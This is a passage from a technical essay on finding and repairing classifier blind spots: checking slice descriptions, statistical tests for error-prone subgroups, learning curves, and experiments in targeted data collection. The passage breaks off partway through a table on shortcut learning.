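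In the zebra example, every photograph in a slice can show a zebra with people even though the network classifies most such photographs correctly. So earlier evaluations that judged slices by whether their members shared a theme didn't test whether the theme described a real failure.

The participants also disagreed with each other. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 slices, such as one showing broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions were different. These figures may understate the disagreement, because Johnson and colleagues counted two descriptions as equivalent if either of two annotators thought so. The annotators disagreed on 22 of the 48 pairs counted as equivalent.

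The participants had no special knowledge of the subject, so radiologists looking at slices of X-rays might do better. Still, the study gives a strong reason to check a hypothesis before acting on it, since collecting data based on a wrong one wastes effort.

### Starting from the description

One way to check a hypothesis is to gather every input that matches its description, including those the classifier gets right. When the data have no column for the property, testers often write a simple rule, such as searching online comments for "Muslim" and "Islam". This rule misses comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey.

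In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) use language models instead. Their system, SemSlicer, turns a description into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the text related to Muslims?" A large model answers the question for a few examples, which then guide a smaller, cheaper model in answering it for every text in the dataset. Neither model is given information about whether the classifier was right, so the search doesn't favour texts it got wrong.

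Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 slices of four text datasets, using existing labels to decide which texts belonged to each slice. They measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. The best fully automatic version averaged 71.6%, and a version in which a person helped write the questions averaged 75.9%. Scores varied widely between slices. The automatic version scored 95.4% for comments about Muslims in a set of artificial test sentences, but only 29.8% for comments about men in a set of real ones. Some apparent mistakes came from gaps in the human labels. When the team read 40 texts that SemSlicer had supposedly included by mistake, they judged that 24 belonged, including a text in the slice about Christians that mentioned "scripture".

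They then tested whether slices of this quality could reveal poor performance. With the existing labels, classifiers did significantly worse than average on seven of the 26 slices. Using SemSlicer's versions, they found all seven, plus one false positive. Sorting 6,000 comments cost about $1.70 per slice, compared with an estimated $432 for crowd workers.

A rough slice can be good enough to show a gap, though the gap will often look smaller than it is. Suppose a classifier gets 40% of a slice wrong and 10% of everything else. If half the texts that SemSlicer returns don't belong in the slice, the measured error rate will be about 25%. For comments about Black people, the classifier's accuracy was 75.0% on the labelled slice and 79.0% on SemSlicer's version, compared with an average of 93.5%.

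The experiment doesn't show that all seven gaps were real. The tests didn't correct for the number of slices, and SemSlicer's slices shared many texts with the labelled ones, so a gap that arose by chance in one set would tend to appear in the other. A tester who keeps revising a description until a gap appears also risks finding one by chance, because every revision is another test. Some revision is unavoidable, though. A researcher who tried SemSlicer first asked for texts about gender, then realised that power imbalance was what mattered and asked for that instead.

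### Newer checks

Work from 2025 and 2026 also tests descriptions. *HiBug2* defines a slice by tags, such as a white teddy bear that is sitting, so anyone can look for more examples in data the search never used. Its experiment found 20 such images in a held-out set. A tester can then measure the error rate on the new matches, though 20 images give only a rough estimate.

Zhang and colleagues object to judging a slice by its error rate alone, because a high rate can come from images that a model has wrongly matched to the description. Their rank-correlation test is meant to avoid this by requiring a correlation of at least 0.5 between matching scores and errors, with a p-value below 0.05. For the description "bicycle partly hidden by a person", finding that a detector misses clearly hidden bicycles more often than slightly hidden ones is better evidence of a blind spot than a high error rate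 in a group with a doubtful boundary. But the test would tend to miss a failure that appears suddenly and affects only a few objects, since most of the scale would show no trend. It also applies the p-value threshold to each description separately, so a long list still needs a correction for multiple comparisons.

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) addresses the length of the list of properties to test. Its procedure, JANUS, tests explanations for a language model's wrong answers, but it needs only a record of which answers were wrong, so it could also be applied to a classifier. The tester fixes a list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, before looking at the errors. JANUS then uses one part of the data to compare error rates with and without each property.

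JANUS creates decoys by shuffling the yes-or-no values among the examples, which shows how large a difference chance can produce. Suppose there are 40 real properties and 100 decoys, and five decoys show a difference of at least 25 percentage points. By chance, about 5% of the real properties, or two, should show a difference that large. If eight of them do, an estimated quarter of those eight are false positives. JANUS picks the lowest threshold at which this estimate is no more than 10%. A property that passes must also show a difference of at least 10 points in the same direction on the rest of the data.

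The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on questions they had designed, some of which required three table lookups instead of one. JANUS confirmed that the three-lookup questions were harder, but it did not confirm any harder groups in samples from two public benchmarks. In one of these samples, a separate search tool called SliceLine found groups with error rates of 85% to 93%, compared with about 51% overall. JANUS did not test the same combinations of properties, so its results don't prove that SliceLine's groups were due to chance.

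One property from an earlier split of that sample shows the effect of selection more clearly. Examples with many names and similar phrases had an error rate 36 points lower than the others (p = 0.008). Because this property was one of 34 candidates, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings, raised the p-value to 0.28. On the held-out examples, the difference shrank to 5 points.

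JANUS did no better than the standard Benjamini–Hochberg correction. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors to remove any real patterns, JANUS confirmed at least one property in 8.5% of runs with the settings for that benchmark, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg with the same held-out check. Using more decoys reduced the gap. JANUS also missed most real differences of moderate size. In simulations with samples the size of the study's (115 to 160 examples), it confirmed a true difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. It confirmed differences 80% of the time only when they were about 36 to 47 points. A failed check on a small sample is therefore weak evidence that a suspected blind spot isn't real.

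### Can a search guarantee that nothing is left?

Checking one described group is simple, but there may be a vast number of groups to check. Checking only broad groups can miss unfairness to narrower ones. Kearns and colleagues imagine a classifier that gives a positive label to all black men and white women and to nobody else. If the four groups are equally large, men and women get positive labels equally often, as do black and white people, so the unfairness appears only when race and gender are considered together.

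With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are about a million ways to choose which ones a group's members must have. The main obstacle to checking all these groups is computing time. Data is less of an obstacle, because the number of examples needed to estimate every group's contribution to the overall rate grows with the number of attributes, not the number of groups.

Kearns and colleagues proved that finding an unfairly treated group is essentially as hard as a problem called weak agnostic learning. In that problem, an algorithm must find a rule that predicts labels somewhat better than guessing whenever a given family contains such a rule, even if no rule in the family is perfect. The two problems are linked because membership in a group with unusually many errors can be used to predict errors. Suppose a classifier gets half of a difficult set of photographs wrong. White animals make up a fifth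 of the set, and the classifier fails on 80% of them and 42.5% of the others. Predicting "wrong" for white animals and "right" for the rest is then correct 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper deals with positive labels and false positives, but the same argument applies to errors if "positive" is replaced with "wrong".

Weak agnostic learning is hard in the worst case, even for simple families such as combinations of attributes. Under standard assumptions, for some data distributions, no algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. So nobody should expect an efficient method to find a blind spot in such a family whenever one exists.

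The result concerns the worst case, so searches may still work on ordinary data. Common algorithms often solve learning problems that are hard in the worst case, and the proof means that an algorithm that learns well on a particular dataset can also be used to audit it. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to search for unfairly treated groups defined by 18 attributes in a dataset on communities and crime, and trained classifiers with roughly equal false positive rates across the groups the regression could find. But this kind of search isn't guaranteed to find an unfairly treated group even when one exists.

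The definition of unfairness also gives little weight to small groups. It multiplies the gap in rates by the group's share of the population, so a 50-point gap for 1% of the population counts the same as a one-point gap for half of it. A classifier can therefore pass an audit that uses this definition and still have a severe blind spot for a small group.

Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness*, asked whether the problem gets easier if the features follow a Gaussian distribution. They considered groups on one side of a flat boundary in the feature space. An efficient algorithm can find an unfairly treated group to any chosen accuracy if the boundary passes through the centre of the data. If the boundary can lie anywhere, then under standard assumptions from cryptography no efficient algorithm is guaranteed even to detect that such a group exists.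 A boundary through the centre of a Gaussian distribution puts half the population on each side, so the first result covers only groups far larger than a typical blind spot.

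## Which failing regions can more data repair?

If a group still has a high error rate on fresh data, the blind spot is probably real, but the error rate doesn't show why the classifier fails there or whether more examples would help. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits a group's expected error into variance, bias and noise. More examples mainly reduce the variance.

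The definitions imagine training the same type of classifier many times, each time on a new random training set. For a given input, the main prediction is the label that most of these classifiers choose. The optimal prediction is the label that is most often correct for inputs with the same features. The parts of the error are then:

- variance: how often a single classifier disagrees with the main prediction
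- bias: how often the main prediction differs from the optimal one
- noise: how often even the optimal prediction is wrong, because inputs with the same features can have different true labels

Suppose 90% of animals with certain features are dogs, and 80% of the classifiers call such an animal a dog. The expected error is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26%. If enough data made all the classifiers agree on "dog", the error would fall to 10%, all of it due to noise.

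Suppose instead that 80% of them call the animal a cat. The expected error is 74%, and it would rise to 90% if more data made all of them agree on "cat". Variance therefore raises a group's error rate only where the main prediction is right.

"Bias" here describes the model, and the usual remedy is a more flexible model. But if a collection contains no white dogs, a classifier trained on any sample from it learns the colour rule, so its error on white dogs also counts as bias. More animals from the same collection won't reduce that error, although a few hundred white dogs might. The decomposition assumes that the training data and the inputs in use come from the same distribution, so a tester has to check separately whether the training data include the group at all.

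### Two groups with different learning curves

A learning curve shows how error changes with the number of training examples, n. Chen and colleagues model each group's curve as a floor plus a term that shrinks as a power of n. The floor is the noise plus any bias that would remain with unlimited data.

Suppose the error for each of two groups is c + a/√n, and the training set contains 400 examples of each.

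| Group | c | a | Error at n = 400 | Error at n = 1,600 | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White dogs | 0.05 | 1 | 10% | 7.5% | 5% |
| Dogs in near darkness | 0.20 | 0.2 | 21% | 20.5% | 20% |

Adding 1,200 photographs of white dogs to the training set prevents 25 errors per 1,000 photographs of white dogs. Adding 1,200 dark photographs prevents only five per 1,000 dark photographs, so collecting them helps less even though their error rate is higher. Dark photographs would have to be five times as common as photographs of white dogs when the classifier is used to justify the same effort. PlaneSpot and Barlow, which rank groups by their error rates and numbers of errors, would put the dark photographs first if the test set contained equal numbers of both.

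In practice, the floor is hard to estimate. The error on white dogs is 15%, 12.1% and 10% at 100, 200 and 400 examples. A curve that has no floor and falls by a third each time the number of examples quadruples gives 15%, 12.2% and 10%, and few test sets are large enough to distinguish the two. At 1,600 examples, the curve with a floor predicts 7.5% and the curve without one predicts 6.7%, which is close enough for planning. With unlimited data, they predict 5% and 0% respectively. A fitted curve therefore gives a reasonable estimate of the error after the next batch of data but a poor estimate of the lowest achievable error.

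Learning curves are less reliable for small groups. *Slice Tuner* (2020) fits one curve per slice to decide where to collect data, and found that the curves fitted to the smallest slices deviated most, so a tester has to refit them as data arrive. Some curves also don't have the assumed shape. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves on classification tasks, found that more curves rise in places or fail to flatten steadily than earlier work had reported.

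Two of the cases Chen and colleagues studied point to different remedies. In the first, a model predicted the star ratings of 13,244 book reviews from their words. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women, and the mean squared error was 0.358 on these and 0.224 on the others. When the team held reviews of men's books at 1,939 and added reviews of women's books, the error on women's books fell well below the error on men's. This is good evidence that the model had too few reviews of women's books. The fitted error floors, 0.0013 and 0.0011, are less believable, since they imply that with enough data, word counts would predict ratings almost perfectly.

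In the second case, a classifier predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. Among patients whose notes were mainly about cancer, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. Larger training sets didn't necessarily reduce these errors, so the team recommended collecting laboratory results and more detailed histories instead, but didn't test this. The lowest error rate, for Hispanic patients, is uncertain because the whole dataset included only 832 of them.

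More data can also narrow one gap between groups and leave another unchanged. In a third task, predicting whether someone earns over $50,000, the model missed 45% of high-earning women and 39% of high-earning men. Among people who weren't high earners, it wrongly predicted a high income for 11% of men and 3% of women. The fitted curves suggest that unlimited data would narrow the gap in missed high earners from 6 points to 4, but leave the gap in false positives at 8 points.

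### Whose examples help a group?

So far, each group's error has depended only on its own examples. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, add the total size of the training set:

error on group g = σ²/n_g^p + τ²/n^q + δ,

where n_g is the number of examples from the group and n is the total. The constant σ measures how much the group needs its own examples, τ measures how much it gains from examples of any kind, and δ is the floor.

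Suppose a group has n_g = 400 examples in a training set of n = 10,000, and its error is 0.04 + 0.8/√n_g + 2/√n, or 10%. Adding 1,200 examples of the group reduces the error to 7.9%. Adding 1,200 examples of other groups reduces it only to 9.9%, and even an unlimited number could not reduce it below 8%.

The relative importance of a group's own examples and the total number of examples varied widely across the five datasets that Rolf and colleagues tested. When a network sorted pictures of animals and vehicles by whether they moved through air or over land, each group gained almost entirely from its own examples. The total mattered more for book reviews, online courses and incomes.

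The formula also gives the best mix of training data for overall accuracy. If p and σ are the same for every group, a group's share of the training data should be proportional to its population share raised to the power 1/(p + 1). Small groups should therefore make up more of the training data than of the population, even if the only goal is overall accuracy. With p = ½, for example, a group that makes up 10% of the population should make up about 19% of the training data.

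To test whether a small sample could guide collection, Rolf and colleagues fitted the curves to 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres and chose the mix that should minimise the error on the worse genre. On average, this mix gave a lower error on that genre than equal shares or population shares, without raising the overall error. But the recommended mix depended heavily on which reviews were in the pilot sample. Over ten pilots, the recommended share of one genre ranged from almost nothing to 4% for a new set of 5,000 reviews, and from almost nothing to 82% for a new set of 40,000. Collecting data in modest batches and refitting the curves after each one seems much safer than planning a large collection from one pilot.

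More data can even make a classifier worse. In the same paper's skin-lesion experiment, 7,401 of the 16,965 training images came from a single study in which every lesion was benign. Leaving that study out raised the AUC on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905.

More recent work casts doubt on the usual rules for choosing which groups need more data. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied a group's share of a fixed training budget from 0% to 100% on digits, chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. A larger share didn't reliably help groups that were rare in the original training data or groups on which the model had done worst. For example, X-rays showing support devices made up less than 20% of the original data, but the model did no better on them when trained on more.

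A better predictor was how far apart two groups lie in the model's representation. Alloula and colleagues measured this among inputs with the same true label, using total variation distance, the largest difference between the proportions of each group that fall in any one region. They proved that if this distance is at most ε and the representation stays fixed, changing the mix of training data can alter a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. For example, if ε = 0.03 and overall accuracy changes by one percentage point, a group's accuracy can change by at most seven.

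The bound permits a large effect when the distance is large, but doesn't guarantee one. In the experiments, though, groups that were farther apart tended to gain more, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.93 when the team trained whole networks. For two large X-ray models, balancing the data by camera view or procedure raised average group accuracy by two or three points, while balancing by gender or race made little difference.

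These results concern exchanging one group's examples for another's. If the exchange doesn't change a group's error, the group's own examples help no more than other examples do, but a larger dataset might still help. The test also needs groups defined without looking at the errors. A cluster chosen because the classifier fails on it will usually lie far from correctly classified inputs with the same label, whatever the cause of the failure.

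### When the recorded features can't separate the classes

Suppose a dataset records only coat colour, and 30% of white animals are dogs and the rest are cats. The best rule calls every white animal a cat and is wrong for 30% of them, however many rows the dataset has. Recording ear shape as well could remove this error, which is called noise and depends on which features are recorded. The survey *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) recommends acquiring new features rather than new examples once performance is close to the noise level.

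Missing features can also corrupt the labels. *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns* (Zhao, Zhang and Zhou) gives the example of a health centre without a CT scanner. Its doctors diagnose asthma or pneumonia in patients who have a cough and breathlessness, although some of these patients have lung cancer. Cancer never appears as a label, so a classifier trained on these records can't learn to predict it. Further records from the same centre will contain the same mistakes.

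Their method first trains a classifier that leaves inputs unlabeled when its confidence is low. If it leaves too many unlabeled, the method collects several candidate measurements for a few inputs each and retrains with each candidate. It discards the worse half of the candidates, collects more data on the rest, and repeats this until one remains. The first classifier still labels the inputs it is confident about, and the retrained one labels the others.

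Zhao and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, hiding one class by giving its training examples the labels of two others. When the starting features were the least informative ones, accuracy rose from 57.5% without new measurements to 87.0% with a budget of 30% of the cost of taking every candidate measurement on every training example. New measurements brought no gain when the starting features were the most informative ones. The experiment didn't compare this with spending the same money on more rows, so the case against more rows rests on the argument, which is sound when the features can't separate the classes.

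The method assumes that confident predictions are correct, so it can't find unknown unknowns in the sense of confident errors, despite the paper's title. Zhao and colleagues leave those for future work. Noise alone should produce doubtful scores, about 70% for "cat" in the coat-colour example. If the classifier gives 98%, something besides noise is wrong, and representative examples should at least correct the score.

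### Regions missing from the pool

Everything above requires some examples of the failing group. If a kind of input has a frequency of 1 in 1,000, a random pool of 2,000 inputs contains none of it with probability

0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 13.5%.

No clustering of that pool can reveal the group. Even when the group is present, it usually has too few members to form a cluster, since the chance of having five or more is only about 5%. A random pool of 20,000 would contain about 20 members, but a larger pool won't help if its source excludes the group.

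Simulation creates the missing inputs instead. For the tests of commercial face detectors described earlier, *Identifying Bias in AI Using Simulation* used a computer-generated head with six adjustable settings: skin type, skin age, two angles of the head, and how far the mouth and eyes were open. Every generated image contains a face, so the search needs no oracle to supply labels.

The search used Bayesian optimisation. It rendered some faces, recorded which ones a detector missed, and fitted a statistical model that predicted the result for every other combination of settings and estimated the uncertainty of each prediction. It then repeatedly rendered the face whose settings best combined predicted failure and uncertainty, updating the model each time. After 800 samples, it had found 724 failures, compared with 503 for random settings.

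Some of those failures probably don't matter. The head could turn up to 145 degrees to either side, so with evenly distributed angles, about 38% of random faces pointed more than 90 degrees away from the camera. Missing the back of a head isn't a blind spot, but a search that rewards misses will tend to select such images. The search also can't find failures caused by anything outside the six settings, such as glasses.

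Later methods change how testers choose or create the images. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) uses a fractional factorial design, a standard way to test many factors with few trials. Six factors with two values each have 64 combinations, but a design with 16 images can still show each value in half the images, so a tester can estimate each factor's effect separately. The smaller design can miss narrow blind spots. If a classifier fails on only one of the 64 combinations, there is only a one in four chance that the 16 images include it.

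Diffusion models generate images from written descriptions, so nobody has to build a 3D scene. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025) used one to look for rare failures in detecting vehicles, and 6.58% of the generated images caused a failure. Some images contained unnatural objects or road markings, which could confuse a detector. The paper reports that the images causing failures were at least as similar to the original photograph as the others. However, it compared only 76 images, and 6.58% of 76 is five, so the comparison could easily have missed a difference.

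People, like the players of Beat the Machine, can find real failures that no designer thought to include, but they are slower than a simulator. Simulators seem better for testing known factors thoroughly, while people seem better at discovering which factors to test. Neither method shows how common a failure is in use, so a tester still needs real examples before deciding how much data to collect. Some methods, such as *SafeFix* (2025), add checked synthetic images to the training data.

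### Telling the causes apart

Once a tester has confirmed a blind spot, relabelling a sample of it is a good first step because it takes little work. Independent experts can label perhaps 100 examples from the group, seeing only what the classifier receives. If they agree with one another but not with the recorded labels, the labels need correcting before anyone collects more data. If they disagree with one another, the input may lack the necessary information. Disagreement doesn't prove this, because a network can sometimes use details that people can't see. One network, for example, identified the scanner model from a hip X-ray.

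The tester should also count the group's training examples. If there are none, the tester has no curve to fit and must first collect a small pilot sample.

With enough examples, the tester can retrain the classifier on several random resamples of the data. If the retrained classifiers give different predictions for the same examples in the group, variance is high and more examples should help. If they all make the same mistakes, the cause may be bias, noise or wrong labels.

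A learning curve then estimates the gain from more data. The tester varies the number of training examples from the group while keeping everything else fixed. Repeating this with examples from other groups shows whether the group needs more examples of its own or would benefit from any additional data.

If the curve is flat, comparing different models on the same data can separate bias from noise. Chen and colleagues point out that the noise is the same for every model, so any difference in error that remains after allowing for variance comes from bias. If a more flexible model does much better, or if retraining the last layer on balanced data greatly improves the result, the original model was at fault. If every model stops at about the same error, the next step is to try a new measurement on a small sample.

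The learning curve needs widely spaced training-set sizes. With 500 test examples from a group, an error rate of 10% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the drop in error on the white dogs from 12.1% at 200 training examples to 10% at 400 could be chance. The drop from 19.1% at 50 examples to 10% at 400 is clear even with a test set of that size. Over the same range, the error on the dark photographs falls only from 22.8% to 21%.

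## What happened when data were collected for the regions found?

A learning curve only predicts what more data will do. To test the prediction, researchers have to add the data, retrain the classifier, and compare it with one that received the same amount of data chosen without the search. Otherwise, any improvement might come from the amount of data added rather than from how it was chosen.

Yu and colleagues made this comparison using slices that their neighbour-graph method, MCSD, had found in two collections. In CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, the classifier correctly classified 76.4% of blond people but only 33.8% of those in the slice. The faces sampled from the slice were all men's. The slice of people who weren't blond showed women in vintage-looking photographs. In CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, the task is to tell ill patients from healthy ones.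 The slice of ill patients consisted of frontal images, and the slice of healthy patients of images taken from the left side.

The team moved validation images that matched these descriptions into the training data and retrained the network three times. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of randomly chosen validation images. They measured worst-group accuracy, using annotated attributes to define the groups.

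| Training data | CelebA: average | CelebA: worst group | CheXpert: average | CheXpert: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 37.8% | 86.7% | 40.3% |
| With random images added | 95.3% | 42.4% | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| With matching images added | 95.4% | 59.8% | 88.7% | 70.1% |

Matching images raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points more than random images did on CelebA, and by 20 points more on CheXpert. The spread between runs was 3 points or less, so luck in training probably doesn't explain the differences. Average accuracy barely differed, so on that measure alone there was little reason to prefer the matching images.

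The CelebA gain is surprisingly large. CelebA's training set is about eight times as large as its validation set, so adding every blond man from the validation data increases their number by only about an eighth. If the error on blond men were inversely proportional to the square root of their number, it would have fallen from 62% to about 59%, but it fell to 40%. The experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on a gain of that size.

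The CheXpert comparison does not separate the effect of camera view from the effect of adding more ill patients. The classifier was right about 45.5% of ill patients and 91.0% of healthy ones, so its average of 86.7% implies that only about a tenth of the images showed ill patients. A random addition would have roughly the same mix, but the matching images may have included a much larger share of ill patients. More examples of this harder class could raise accuracy on it even if the camera view didn't matter. A random sample with the same mix of ill and healthy patients as the matching images would have separated the two effects.

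Finding the matching images was also much easier than it would be in practice. CelebA labels each person's sex and CheXpert labels the view, so the team only had to filter existing data. Vintage photographs had no such label, so the team added the images that MCSD had put in that slice. In practice, a tester first has to describe an unlabelled slice correctly, which participants in Johnson and colleagues' study managed only about half the time. Someone then has to find new images that fit the description, and these will usually come from other cameras or websites.

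### Retrieving more of what the training set already holds

Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *VISLIX*, started from slices that people had chosen. They trained an object detector to find people in PASCAL, a collection of everyday photographs. Their system clusters the detector's errors using features of both the object and its surroundings, and language models describe each cluster. Three machine-learning practitioners with experience of driver-assistance systems used it to select eight slices. One slice, people with horses, was selected after a practitioner noticed a dense patch of errors on the system's map that the clustering had missed.

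For each slice, the team then searched the training set for similar photographs, selecting three times as many as the slice contained. They measured similarity in two ways, by how close a photograph was to the centre of the slice's embeddings and by how well it fit the slice's written description according to CLIP. They repeated the selected photographs until the set was as large as the original training set, then trained the detector on it for one more epoch (one pass through the data). As a control, they trained another copy of the detector for one more epoch on the original data.

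Each cell below gives precision (the share of detections that were actually people) and recall (the share of people the detector found).

| Slice | Before | One more ordinary epoch | One epoch on images retrieved by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles | 54.7%, 78.8% | 64.8%, 79.7% | 68.2%, 87.3% |
| Boats | 60.7%, 70.8% | 62.8%, 68.1% | 61.3%, 79.2% |
| People in vehicles, first slice | 52.0%, 68.8% | 55.4%, 66.2% | 59.0%, 72.7% |
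| People in vehicles, second slice | 38.8%, 60.0% | 45.7%, 56.0% | 39.5%, 65.3% |
| Indoor scenes, first slice | 39.1%, 77.6% | 38.1%, 73.7% | 53.7%, 76.3% |
| Infants | 57.8%, 70.7% | 63.4%, 77.6% | 69.1%, 81.0% |
| Indoor scenes, second slice | 41.5%, 75.6% | 46.8%, 82.2% | 59.7%, 82.2% |
| Horses | 41.9%, 72.7% | 35.1%, 67.3% | 42.9%, 76.4% |
| All photographs | 60.9%, 79.9% | 60.7%, 77.8% | 65.5%, 82.7% |

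With text retrieval, precision rose by 13 to 18 points on bicycles and both indoor slices. It rose by about one point or less on boats, horses and the second vehicle slice, though recall improved on all three. Of the 16 slice figures, only recall on the first indoor slice fell, compared with seven figures that fell after an ordinary epoch. Retrieval by embedding also lowered only one figure, but its gains in precision were mostly smaller. Yan and colleagues suggest that text retrieves a more varied set of images.

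Mean average precision, a single score that combines precision and recall, was 75.4% before the extra training. It rose to 78.8% with retrieval by embedding and 78.5% with text, but fell to 72.7% after an ordinary epoch, which is one more pass through the same data. Since an ordinary epoch can move the score by nearly three points, a gain of about three points from a single training run is modest evidence that retrieval helped. The description of the retraining set is also ambiguous, and could mean that the set included the photographs in the eight slices, which came from the validation set. If so, the detector was tested on some photographs it had already trained on.

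Retrieving images by text depends on an accurate description. The practitioners agreed with 65% of the system's explanations and disagreed with 14%. For one slice of a dog detector, the explanation was that the detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of dogs, but more likely these objects hid part of the dog. A search based on that explanation could return many photographs of towels and pillows and few of partly hidden dogs.

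Some slices needed better labels rather than more photographs. In the airport images, a car detector found at least one car that the labeller had missed. Another practitioner attributed many of a chair detector's false alarms on couches to inconsistent labelling. More training images labelled the same way wouldn't help with either problem.

### Dividing a budget between known groups

Neither of these experiments gathered new images. One *Slice Tuner* experiment did, paying people on Mechanical Turk four cents for each face photograph they found on the web. The groups were eight combinations of race and gender, fixed in advance, so the experiment tested how to divide a collection budget rather than how to discover a blind spot. Workers took an average of 68 seconds to find a photograph of a Black man and 105 seconds to find one of an Indian woman, and the method counted the photograph of the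 Indian woman as 1.5 times as expensive.

*Slice Tuner* fits a learning curve to each group and predicts its loss after dᵢ new examples as

Lᵢ = bᵢ × (nᵢ + dᵢ)^(−aᵢ),

where nᵢ is the current number of examples. It then chooses the purchases that minimise

Σᵢ Lᵢ + λ Σᵢ max(0, Lᵢ / A − 1)

within the budget, where A is the current average loss. The first sum favours groups whose loss would fall fastest. The second adds a penalty for every group that remains worse than average, and λ sets how much that penalty counts.

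Buying examples of one group can affect the others, but the curves don't account for this. The method therefore buys in batches and refits the curves whenever the balance between groups has changed too much. Suppose two groups have ten examples each and the plan is to buy 10 more of one and 40 more of the other, which would raise the ratio of their sizes from 1 to 2.5. If the ratio may change by at most 1, the method buys only half of each amount, 5 and 20, which brings the ratio to 2, and then makes a new plan.

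The next table compares spending the whole budget on one plan with refitting along the way. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothes, and Mixed-MNIST adds handwritten digits. UTKFace is the face collection, and AdultCensus contains income records. The largest gap is the biggest difference in loss between any group and the whole dataset.

| Data (budget) | Average loss: before → one plan → refitted plans | Largest gap: before → one plan → refitted plans |
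|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (6,000) | 0.423 → 0.327 → 0.302 | 0.617 → 0.542 → 0.319 |
| Mixed-MNIST (6,000) | 0.299 → 0.266 → 0.227 | 0.691 → 1.169 → 0.398 |
| UTKFace (3,000) | 0.590 → 0.578 → 0.572 | 0.207 → 0.197 → 0.184 |
| AdultCensus (500) | 0.264 → 0.253 → 0.252 | 0.168 → 0.150 → 0.144 |

On Mixed-MNIST, the single plan lowered the average loss but increased the largest gap by about 70%. Refitting the curves avoided this increase. The allocations were also very uneven. With refitted plans, one Fashion-MNIST clothing class received 1,701 of the 6,000 new pictures and another received none.

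For every dataset except UTKFace, the team simulated collection by releasing examples they had held back, so the new data came from the same source as the old. The gains on UTKFace were much smaller than on the two simulated image collections, and about as small as on AdultCensus. The new photographs roughly doubled the collection, but the average loss fell by only 3%. In a separate comparison, collecting equal numbers of photographs for every group gave a loss of 0.554, and *Slice Tuner* gave 0.547, with uncertainties of 0.005 and 0.004. The average gap was 0.081 and 0.071, respectively, again with uncertainties nearly as large as the difference. Photographs from arbitrary websites may have helped less than photographs from the original source would have, or the task may gain little from more data, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

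A tester also has to decide how much average performance to give up for the worst group, because learning curves can't determine this. On Fashion-MNIST, raising λ from 0 to 10 reduced the largest gap from 0.402 to 0.217 but increased the average loss from 0.284 to 0.317.

### Writing examples for a language model's weaknesses

For language models, another model can write the missing examples. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a better list of weaknesses leads to more useful training data. Its method has a language model name the skill each benchmark question requires, then applies k-means repeatedly to the embeddings of those skills to build a tree from broad skills to narrow ones. On the MATH benchmark of mathematics problems, for example, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions on counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those on geometric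 relationships involving trigonometry.

The method reports a skill as a weakness if the model's accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold on that skill and on each of its sufficiently large sub-skills. If a model does badly on algebra only because of abstract algebra, the search therefore continues down to abstract algebra. The tests do not correct for the number of skills, and Zeng and colleagues leave users to account for this when choosing the threshold.

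They then retrained two models, Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B on data-science programming. A separate language model wrote the new questions and answers. In the baseline, this model received only a general description of the benchmark's subject, and in the other conditions it received a weakness picked at random from the list that EvalTree or one of two competing methods produced. Every condition used the same number of new questions, and the team repeated the training with five random seeds.

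Data collected for the weaknesses EvalTree found gave the largest improvement on both benchmarks. On mathematics, the gain in accuracy was 2.5 times the gain from the general description. This ratio doesn't show how large the gains were, since gains of 1 and 2.5 points would give the same ratio as gains of 4 and 10. The new data even did slightly better than questions taken from the benchmark's profiling set, which was used to find the weaknesses.

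This is good evidence that the quality of the search affects the value of the data, because the competing lists received the same treatment. It is weaker evidence about blind spots, because the comparison measures accuracy on the whole test set and not on the weaknesses. A model could improve overall without improving at its weakest skill. The method also needs a model that can both write the data and solve the problems, and no such source of data exists for X-rays of a rare fracture, for example.

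### How a repair can create another blind spot

Adding examples of one group can raise a classifier's loss on others. *Slice Tuner* showed this with UTKFace, where the task is to predict race. The experiment started with 50 photographs of white men and 300 of each other group, then added only photographs of white men. The loss on white women fell, since they share a label with white men, but the loss on most of the other groups rose. The more the balance between groups changed, the larger these effects became.

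A repair can also move the classifier from one shortcut to another. The cat-and-dog example shows this if we add a third feature, background, coded +2 for outdoors and −2 for indoors. Colour is still ±3 and shape ±1. At first, all the training dogs are black and outdoors, and the cats are white and indoors. For every animal, y × x is (3, 2, 1) for colour, background and shape, so the weights grow in those proportions.

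A tester discovers the white-dog blind spot and collects white dogs and black cats until all four combinations of colour and species are equally common. But the new dogs are also outdoors and the new cats are also indoors. For the new animals, y × x is (−3, 2, 1), so the pushes on the colour weight cancel and it stays at zero. The weights now grow in the proportions (0, 2, 1). If training stops in both cases when the original animals have a logit of 5, the results are:

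| Animal | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| White dog outdoors | "Cat", 81% confidence | "Dog", 99% confidence |
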